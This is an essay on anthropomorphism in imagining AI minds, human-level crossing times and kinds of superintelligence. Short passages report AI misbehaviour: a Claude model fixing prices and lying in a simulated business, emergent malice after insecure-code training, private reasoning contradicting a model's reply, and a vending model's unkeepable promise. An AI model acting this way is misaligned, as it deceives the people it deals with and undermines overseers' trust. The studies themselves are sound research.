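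Fiction also offers examples of machine minds. A 2018 report by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found that stories about AI in the English-speaking West often give it a human form and tend towards extreme hopes or fears. The human form is partly a matter of storytelling, because an actor can play a robot but not a program that adjusts electricity prices. It also fits the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's argument that human-like characters are easier to remember and pass on.

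Experiments with drawings show how examples could have this effect. In one, 140 children and 60 adults saw different numbers of imaginary animals, all with antennae, four legs and a tail, before drawing their own. The more examples the children saw, the more likely they were to draw antennae. Older children and adults drew more original animals when they had seen fewer examples. Professional engineers who had seen a sample design for a spill-proof cup also tended to reproduce its features, even when told to avoid them. Similarly, a lifetime of films about robots could make people think of robots first when someone mentions AI. In a British survey that Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published in 2019, 25% of respondents thought AI meant robots.

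It's hard to say how much fiction contributes to this habit. Ward found that science fiction writers structure their creatures in the same predictable way as students, so their stories may result from the habit as well as contribute to it. When his team's 71 students explained their aliens, only 19% mentioned influences such as science fiction books and films, far fewer than mentioned real animals. People may not always know what influenced them, but this finding gives little support to the idea that fiction is the main reason they imagine familiar creatures.

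### From aliens to superintelligence

There is little direct evidence on how people imagine AGI or superintelligence. In the 2023 American survey, 63% of respondents favoured banning AI smarter than humans, but that doesn't show what they imagined such AI would be like. Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general, and most people probably had current products in mind.

The laboratory results are limited evidence about how people imagine machine minds. Ward's participants were mostly North American college students who had a short time to draw a body. Someone who spends years thinking about superintelligence has more time to notice a human starting point and reject it, although the engineers' cups suggest that expertise offers little protection. It may also be harder to notice a human wish for status in an imagined mind than two familiar eyes in a drawing of an alien. If so, the habit could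 be stronger for minds than for bodies, but Ward's drawings cannot show whether it is.

Part of his method could easily be applied to machine minds. Researchers could ask one group to list the first intelligent things that come to mind, and ask another to describe a mind far more capable than any human's, including what it wants and how it makes decisions. If people copy whatever comes to mind first, the descriptions should resemble the items at the top of the lists. In 1994 those would probably have been famous scientists and film robots. Now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many might think of a chatbot first and picture superintelligence as a more knowledgeable version of the polite assistant on their phone. That starting point would still be rather human, because chatbots learn from human writing and speak as "I".

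## Which mistakes do human analogies cause, and when do they help?

Someone who imagines a machine's mind by altering a human one can make opposite mistakes. They may expect the machine to have wishes it lacks, or deny that it has an ability because the machine doesn't work the way a person does. They may also conclude that something so unlike a person cannot do much harm. Correcting one of these mistakes can easily lead to another. But human analogies are sometimes right, especially for LLMs, which learn from human writing.

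### Expecting human wishes and common sense

Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a co-founder of MIRI, uses them as an example of anthropomorphism in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book published in 2008. The artists gave a creature with a separate evolutionary history a human man's taste in women, probably without asking whether a giant insect would find her attractive.

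People predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works because humans have much the same emotions, and every powerful intelligence their ancestors met was another human. It doesn't work for a machine unless the machine has those emotions too. People resent insults because evolution made them capable of resentment, but a machine would be spiteful or ambitious only if something in its design or training made it so. Yudkowsky therefore argues against assuming by default that a machine has these traits, though his argument doesn't rule out an ambitious machine.

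The assumption that a machine will have common sense is harder to notice. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices, and would then act to bring it about. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling faces might respond just as well to a tiny picture of a smiley face. A powerful enough machine might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Any person would know that Hibbard didn't mean this, so someone who imagines a person in the machine's place can easily miss the problem.

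Hibbard replied that such a powerful machine would recognise human expressions better than people do. LLMs later turned out to usually understand what people mean, which gives his reply some support. But a machine could know exactly what Hibbard meant and still pursue the goal it learned in training.

### Denying an ability because it works differently

The primatologist Frans de Waal accused researchers of the opposite mistake with animals, and coined the word "anthropodenial" for it. For example, elephants had failed the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by using a mirror to inspect a mark on its own body. But the researchers had used a mirror much smaller than an elephant. In 2006, de Waal and two colleagues gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about two and a half metres tall, and one of them repeatedly touched a white cross on her forehead. Although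 only one of the three passed, that is enough to refute the claim that elephants cannot pass the test.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers treat LLMs in a similar way. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student may pass an exam without the ability by cheating, or fail despite having it because of nerves. AI researchers often warn that a model may have passed a test without the ability, but they ask much less often whether a model failed despite having it.

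One of their cases concerns sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty". Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching the verbs to the right nouns. But the people received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any tested on people.

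A dispute over whether LLMs can reason by analogy is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues showed that LLMs could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which LLMs do badly without a tool such as a programming language. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

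This kind of defence could excuse any failure, since there is always some other ability to blame. It is convincing only if the model succeeds when researchers remove the supposed obstacle, as happened with the nested sentences.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if its method differs from the human one. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers in a circle, as on a clock, where four hours after ten is two. It represented the numbers as rotations and combined them using trigonometry. Hardly anyone adds like that, but the method gave correct answers for pairs of numbers that the network had never seen. Failing on new pairs, as a table of memorised sums would, is a much better reason to deny that something can add than its use of an unfamiliar method.

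The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes the related complaint that critics compare machines with a flattering idea of people. Critics often say, for example, that a child can learn what a cup is from one or two examples, while a network needs thousands. Buckner points out that the child sees those few cups from many angles and distances, and so learns from far more than one or two examples. This narrows the gap for vision but does little to narrow it for language.

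People have also been too confident about what machines would never do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, mentions past claims that no machine would invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. Confident forecasts that machines would succeed have often been wrong too, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast about jobs.

### Assuming that whatever is unlike us is harmless

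The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that stories about AI taking over the world project alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. He is right that skill at reaching goals doesn't by itself include a wish to dominate anyone, but that doesn't mean a machine without human drives is safe.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments for not worrying about AI, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He attributes the worry to people confusing progress in one aspect of AI with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". But software can do serious harm without feelings or a will of its own. In 2012, faulty trading software lost the Knight Capital Group $460 million in 45 minutes, as Fox recounts.

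The Knight case shows that harm doesn't require a human-like motive, but the damage was limited and people were able to stop it. Whether a machine without human drives could cause a much larger disaster depends on its goals and abilities. Some arguments in the survey don't assume that harm requires a human-like motive. The computer scientist Michael Littman says that designing protections against AGI now is like trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. His argument is about timing, and it would apply equally to a very human-like machine.

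### How far is it from a dull person to Einstein?

Yudkowsky also thinks people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They usually picture a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argues that the two would be almost indistinguishable on a scale that included mice, chimpanzees and every possible machine, because human brains all have nearly the same design. So an AI could improve steadily for decades while everyone still called it stupid, then go from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. He didn't expect exactly this, mainly because he expected self-improving AI to speed up rather than improve steadily, but he did think AI would seem to leap past people.

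If the human range is so narrow, machines should cross it quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that they generally haven't. The group later compiled dates for when machines crossed it on several tasks.

| Task | Machines reached beginner or untrained level | Machines reached or passed the best human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
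| English draughts | About 1956, or 1961 at the latest | 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the clearest record because players have Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner is rated around 800, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The first complete chess program played at about beginner level, so computers spent almost half a century inside the human range and hardly any time below it. They gained about 43 points a year until 2006 and about 47 a year from then to 2020. These figures are rough because the early ratings come from graphs without sources, but they show no sudden jump.

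The dates for the other games are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia and reports discrepancies in it. The 1994 date marks when the program Chinook became champion, after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies partly on informed guesses because the early programs didn't play in tournaments.

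Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's picture much better. The task was to name what a photograph showed, with five guesses allowed. Computers took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then only three to pass a trained one, as their error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.5%. But this human range partly reflects who was tested. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained level on the median of five people, the researchers and a few friends, and the trained level on one person who had practised on the categories. If thousands of people had competed at the task for a living, as they do at chess, the best might have been much better.

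Progress can also look sudden when it isn't. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes how Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol within six months. Yudkowsky was right that AI could seem to leap past people, but in Go this was largely because most people noticed only those six months and missed the decades programs had spent improving at the level of weaker players.

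AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that human ability spans a narrow range. Two brains can be nearly identical and still perform very differently if one has a fault. Removing a random part from a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean an engineer can improve it by adding a random part. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has much the same brain structure as a living one, but nobody would conclude from this that a thinking machine is easy to build.

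These dates show how long machines took, which may depend on how many people were working on the problem and how fast computers were improving. They are little evidence of how much room there is above the human level. There is certainly some in chess, where the best program in 2020 was rated 3558, almost 700 points above any human.

#### Progress since 2023

LLMs have crossed parts of the human range much faster than the board-game programs did. In mathematics, GPT-4 scored poorly in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had a near-perfect score on research-level problems. The tests are different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but three and a half years is close to the time image recognition took. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, the best score went from far below the average person's to probably above it in about six months. However, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4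 at storing new memories.

This pattern doesn't fit a single arrow moving along a scale, at any speed. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, though he put it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Some of his defenders add that LLMs reached a roughly human level by imitating human writing, and that progress then slowed because of the limits of imitation. That may be true of LLMs, but it doesn't explain why progress in chess took decades, since chess programs improved mainly by searching more positions.

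### Reading a machine's score as if it were a person's

Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that exams written for people rely on facts about people that may not apply to machines. For example, bar examiners assume that candidates haven't memorised thousands of books and a large part of the internet. A candidate who had might pass with little ability to handle a new case.

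GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Researchers at Apple found another weakness by adding irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the total, so he has 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. A child who had solved hundreds of these problems might make the same mistake, but someone who could do university mathematics almost certainly wouldn't.

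The kiwi study is from the early days of reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. In a more recent example, Astra scored about twice as high on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness with no reasoning before its moves as it did at the "low" reasoning setting. People don't usually do half as well at a game when they think briefly before moving.

Scores can also be misleading about jobs. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would be better at the work within five years. Mitchell reports that ten years later AI hasn't replaced any radiologists, and that there is a shortage of them. This is partly because radiologists do more than classify images. A person who reads scans well has usually been through medical school and can do the rest of the job, but a program that reads scans well may not be able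 to do anything else.

Models that score better on programming tests tend to be more useful to programmers, so Mitchell exaggerates a little when she says that benchmark scores rarely predict what an AI can do in the real world.

### When the analogy with people works

Mitchell suspects that the mistake starts with thinking of an AI system as an individual. Some researchers prefer to compare LLMs to libraries, markets or the printing press, which give people access to what others know. The choice of metaphor has practical consequences. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person learning from textbooks, an argument that would make no sense if people thought of the AI as a library.

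But the library comparison also leads to poor predictions. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Comparing the model to an unscrupulous manager would have predicted this behavior better.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why an LLM might behave like a person. To predict the next word of a story or an online argument, a model has to predict what the characters or participants will do, which depends on what they want and believe. A model trained on enough human writing therefore learns to imitate many characters. Further training then favours one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. On this view, it is risky to treat the LLM itself as a person, but reasonable to think about the assistant as one would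 about a character in a novel.

The theory makes sense of some strange results. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security holes, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. On this theory, someone who secretly sabotages other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training pushed the model towards a malicious character rather than only teaching it a programming habit. When researchers changed the training examples so that the user had asked for insecure code, the model did not express malice in other conversations. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully.

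Researchers have also found signs of these characters inside the networks. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controlled much of the bad behaviour caused by such training. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested models on passages that conveyed emotion without using emotional words, a method from clinical psychology. Models represented the emotions equally well before and after assistant training, which suggests that they learned to do so from human writing, as the theory claims. This doesn't show that the models have emotions, since any model that predicts stories well has to track how the characters feel.

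Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Marks and colleagues were explaining results that other people had already found. In 2026, Tice and colleagues ran a better test by changing the characters in the training text and checking whether the assistant changed with them. Adding more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. So there is now a specific reason to expect an LLM to have some motives like those of humans or film characters, a possibility that Yudkowsky's general argument about machines had left open.

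### Where the analogy fails

The human analogy is worst at predicting what a model will get wrong. LLMs with advanced mathematical abilities have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues also describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, whether 3 + 5 = 8. Its private reasoning concluded that the equation was correct, but its reply to the user was that the equation was incorrect, followed by an apology and a correction.

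Marks and colleagues think that when the model makes odd mistakes, it is still trying to imitate a sensible person but lacks the ability to do it properly. Similarly, a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and anything else can count as a limitation of the model. It implies that the odd mistakes should become rarer as models get better at prediction. Mitchell says the mistakes haven't gone away, but neither she nor Marks and colleagues measure whether they have become rarer.

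A model can also imitate a person too well. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business, the model told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Someone reasoning by analogy with human shopkeepers would have predicted the promise quite well, but would not have predicted that the model couldn't keep it.

LLMs are also not reliable substitutes for particular people. Social scientists have started asking them to play survey respondents, and *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) reports that they reproduce some patterns in human behaviour, with accuracy that varies between tasks and populations. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that as descriptions became more detailed, the simulated people became more alike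 and often less accurate, whereas a novelist who knows more about a character can usually make that character more distinctive. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that many of the characters a model can play may have no stable profile, in which case a character's past behaviour would be little help in predicting what it does next.

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the assistant's character explains everything an AI system does. The LLM may be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, or it may have its own aims and play the character only to achieve them. In the second case, a good judge of human character could understand the assistant perfectly and still fail to predict what the system would do.

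The analogy may also become less useful as companies change how they build AI. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue that researchers have unnecessarily assumed that LLMs must reason in ordinary language, as people often seem to. Geiping and colleagues have built a model that can repeat its internal calculations before producing a word. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it handled a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more it switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", without writing down any reasoning that a person could read to find out why.

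## What could intelligence beyond the human level consist of?

A machine that did the same things as people, but more effectively, might write reports faster, make fewer mistakes and work through the night. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a mind a speed superintelligence if it is fast enough. The book also describes a collective superintelligence, in which a great many minds work together, and a quality superintelligence, which can think in ways that people cannot.

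### A faster mind

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

Computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book. But a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because it may need an enormous number of operations to do the work of one neuron.

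A fast mind would also spend a lot of time waiting. If a bacterial culture takes a day to grow, the wait would feel like almost three years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. A project that is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments would finish at most ten times faster, however fast the thinking became. Mathematics and programming need few experiments, so they would gain much more from speed than biology would.

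Greater speed also doesn't let a mind do anything it couldn't do with unlimited time. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. Deutsch, who holds that advanced minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, would answer that people have already passed a threshold that dogs haven't.

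### Many minds

Companies and scientific fields are weak forms of collective intelligence. A group can become more capable by adding members or organising them better, and it does best on work that can be split into parts. A thousand proofreaders can check a thousand pages in the time one takes to check a single page. But ten people searching the web for the same fact will find it only slightly sooner than one person.

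Chess is hard to divide among many people. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won, even though the group played far better than most of its members could have alone.

AI systems could avoid some of the problems of human groups. Bostrom points out that copies of one program could all have the same goal, whereas the members of a large organisation never entirely agree. However, identical copies would make the same mistakes, so consulting a second copy would lack one of the main benefits of asking a second person.

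It's unclear how much a vast number of extra researchers would achieve. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter blames the organisation of science, because researchers can't keep up with one another's results. Another, who worked on the material graphene, replies that the easy experiments have already been done, and that each of their own had to be much more complicated than the last. Well-coordinated copies of an AI could solve the problem of keeping up with results, but they would face the same increasingly complicated experiments as people do.

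Bostrom adds that a collective superintelligence need not be wise. It could invent most kinds of technology and still fail to take precautions against one that destroyed it.

### A better mind

Quality is the hardest form of superintelligence to specify. Bostrom compares it to the difference between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. Someone who has lost the ability to recognise faces doesn't get it back by looking for longer. A quality superintelligence would have abilities that all humans lack, just as that person lacks face recognition.

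Bostrom can describe the problems that would need such abilities only in general terms. They would have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately, so a large team couldn't solve them piece by piece. He suggests some scientific breakthroughs and kinds of strategy as candidates, and speculates that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are badly suited to it. Philosophy's slow progress is weak evidence, since we would also expect it if the questions were confused or had no answers.

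In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers defined "AI++" as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Pereira (2017) adopts this definition in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* and says that it would require a rigorously defined scale of intelligence, but thinks such a scale should be achievable.

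The comparison is vivid, but it can't serve as a measure without a scale. Suppose the scale is the number of neurons. A mouse has about 71 million and a human about 86 billion. If "as far beyond" means the same difference, an AI++ would need the equivalent of 172 billion neurons, twice the human number. If it means the same ratio, it would need about 100 trillion. These readings differ by a factor of 600, and the definition doesn't specify which is meant. Neuron count is also a poor scale for intelligence, since an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, more than the first reading requires.

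Intelligence beyond the human level is easier to imagine if we look at what machines already do better than people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, name three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have.

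### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, and Go players were conventionally taught that such a move gave away too much territory. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

That figure came from AlphaGo itself. DeepMind first trained it on thousands of games between strong players, so it could estimate what a person would do, and then had it play against versions of itself. It could therefore rate a move as very unlikely for a human and still choose it because it estimated that the move would help it win. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous autumn, tells Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would ever have made the move. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee had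 thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him that it was creative.

A low probability doesn't show that a move is beyond human ability, though, because terrible moves are usually unlikely too. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, to Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win.

A later program, AlphaGo Zero, owed much of its strength to the computation it used to look ahead. The program, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. Its Elo rating on DeepMind's scale was 5,185, but only 3,055 when its neural network chose moves without looking ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was rated 3,739.

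In chess, however, a program made up for less computation by being better at selecting which positions to examine. The program, AlphaZero, came from the same company and had taught itself several games. It played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6 while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. This is probably the clearest sign of a difference in quality rather than speed, at least between two machines.

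Even a program that beats every champion can have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. Researchers used another program to search for weaknesses in a leading Go program, and found that it often failed to detect a large ring of stones slowly closing around one of its groups. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the technique and in 2023 used it to beat the leading program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

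### What Go players learned

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The study scored each move by using KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

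The quality of human Go play had barely changed for 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart earlier from sequences from past games.

Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it still scored lower on average, but by only about 0.1 points, because new moves had improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. These amounts are small for a single move, but Shin and colleagues studied 30 moves by each player in each game.

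The players seem to have learned something general rather than just memorised the program's moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found that the remaining moves had improved too. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that players made better decisions when they followed strategies suggested by AI.

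One weakness is that KataGo did the scoring. Players who trained with similar programs may have picked up their style as well as their strength, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. But the programs easily beat people, so playing more like them is probably an improvement.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero's neural network and teach them to four chess grandmasters.

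AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. When it considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and rates some higher than others. Schut and colleagues looked for a small set of weights on the numbers that gave every position along a higher-rated continuation a higher score than the corresponding position along a lower-rated one. They treated each such set as a candidate concept, since it might represent whatever made AlphaZero rate that continuation higher.

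The researchers then tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest because the concepts' weights fitted positions from human games at least as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games, so these concepts were probably not new.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

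| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king's defence. In one continuation, this allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and gradually gain the advantage. Chess players know each of these devices, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster.

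The experiment is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice, easier puzzles in the second round, or learning to look for strange moves. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose a different one.

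The result also cannot show that everything AlphaZero knows is learnable, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

### Proofs that machines write

A mathematical proof can be correct even if nobody understands it. In 2016, three computer scientists used a supercomputer to settle a question about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read. But people understand how the program divided the problem into cases, and other programs can check the result, so the proof is an example of superhuman computation but not of superhuman insight.

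AI-written proofs are usually much shorter, and people can often follow them. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement about factorials, one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. The mathematician Terence Tao considered that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. But he pointed out that the proof used methods similar to those in existing papers, and that few people had probably tried the problem, because its original wording was faulty and a sensible version had existed for only a few months.

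Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is what Erdős meant. Deciding this was the hard part of checking this problem's wording.

Proofs written in ordinary prose need experts to check them. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians that included Martin Hairer and Daniel Spielman published ten research questions whose answers they had kept private. OpenAI submitted its model's attempts. Specialists who examined them understood one of the proofs well enough to find fault with it, and OpenAI withdrew its claim that the proof was probably correct.

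OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which still needed independent scrutiny on September 10, 2026, would, if correct, be far more important than either of these examples. The proof would be better evidence of a quality superintelligence if nobody could summarise its main idea, even after years of study, than if it were brilliant but graduate students could learn it the following year.

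### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Some tasks cannot be done better than humans can already do them. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence could not beat a careful player. English draughts also has a limit on how well it can be played, since perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as researchers proved in 2007. The limits on more open-ended tasks are harder to identify.

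Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence is always tied to a body, an environment and a culture. He imagined putting a human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He also noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, about the same as that of many unremarkable scientists. In his view, a person's surroundings limit what their intelligence can achieve, so a cleverer brain wouldn't accomplish much more on its own. He was mainly arguing against the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself more and more intelligent, not the idea that machines could surpass people.

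Yudkowsky replied that human brains work in many places very unlike the one they evolved in, including the Moon. Different environments have enough in common for the same methods of learning to work in all of them. The evidence about IQ is also less clear than Chollet suggests. A long-running American study followed children who were in the top 1% for mathematical ability at age 13. The top quarter of this group were more likely to earn doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter. In any case, differences between people are weak evidence of what a mind outside the human range could do.

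AlphaZero is some evidence for both men's views. It surpassed centuries of human chess knowledge without any human culture. But it could do this only because the rules of chess are known exactly, so it could generate as much experience as it needed inside a computer. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effects on the human body that well, and Chollet's argument suggests that an isolated machine is unlikely to work out such effects by thought alone. His argument is much weaker against an AI that runs laboratories and talks with millions of people, because its surroundings would be richer in some ways than any scientist's.

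### Problems that grow too fast

For some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so faster computers help surprisingly little. If a computer needs a day to solve such a problem with 100 items, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about 110 items in a day.

| Speed | Largest problem it can solve in a day |
|---|---|
| Original computer | 100 items |
| About 1,000 times faster | 110 items |
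| About 1 million times faster | 120 items |
| About 1 billion times faster | 130 items |

A cleverer method could get around this, if one exists. Mathematicians have proved that none exists for perfect play in chess extended to boards of any size. For many other problems, including finding the shortest route through a set of points, most researchers believe no method is fast in every case, but nobody has proved it.

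Few practical goals require a perfect answer in every case. AlphaZero doesn't play perfect chess, and it doesn't need to. In 2006, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Trying every route would have been hopeless, but the points had structure that their methods could exploit.

Good encryption is designed to have no such structure. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every possible 128-bit key. If the encryption has no hidden flaw, being more intelligent won't help anyone guess the key. But a superintelligence that wanted to read an encrypted message could look for a mistake in the software, or persuade someone to hand over the key.

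### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose they double every day. Measurements 1,000 times more precise would then extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more precise would extend it by about 20 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements 2^365 times more precise, a number with 110 digits.

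The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before. If he was right, no amount of intelligence or data would make it possible to reliably forecast a particular storm months ahead. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts has used chaos to argue more generally that a superintelligence would not be omniscient.

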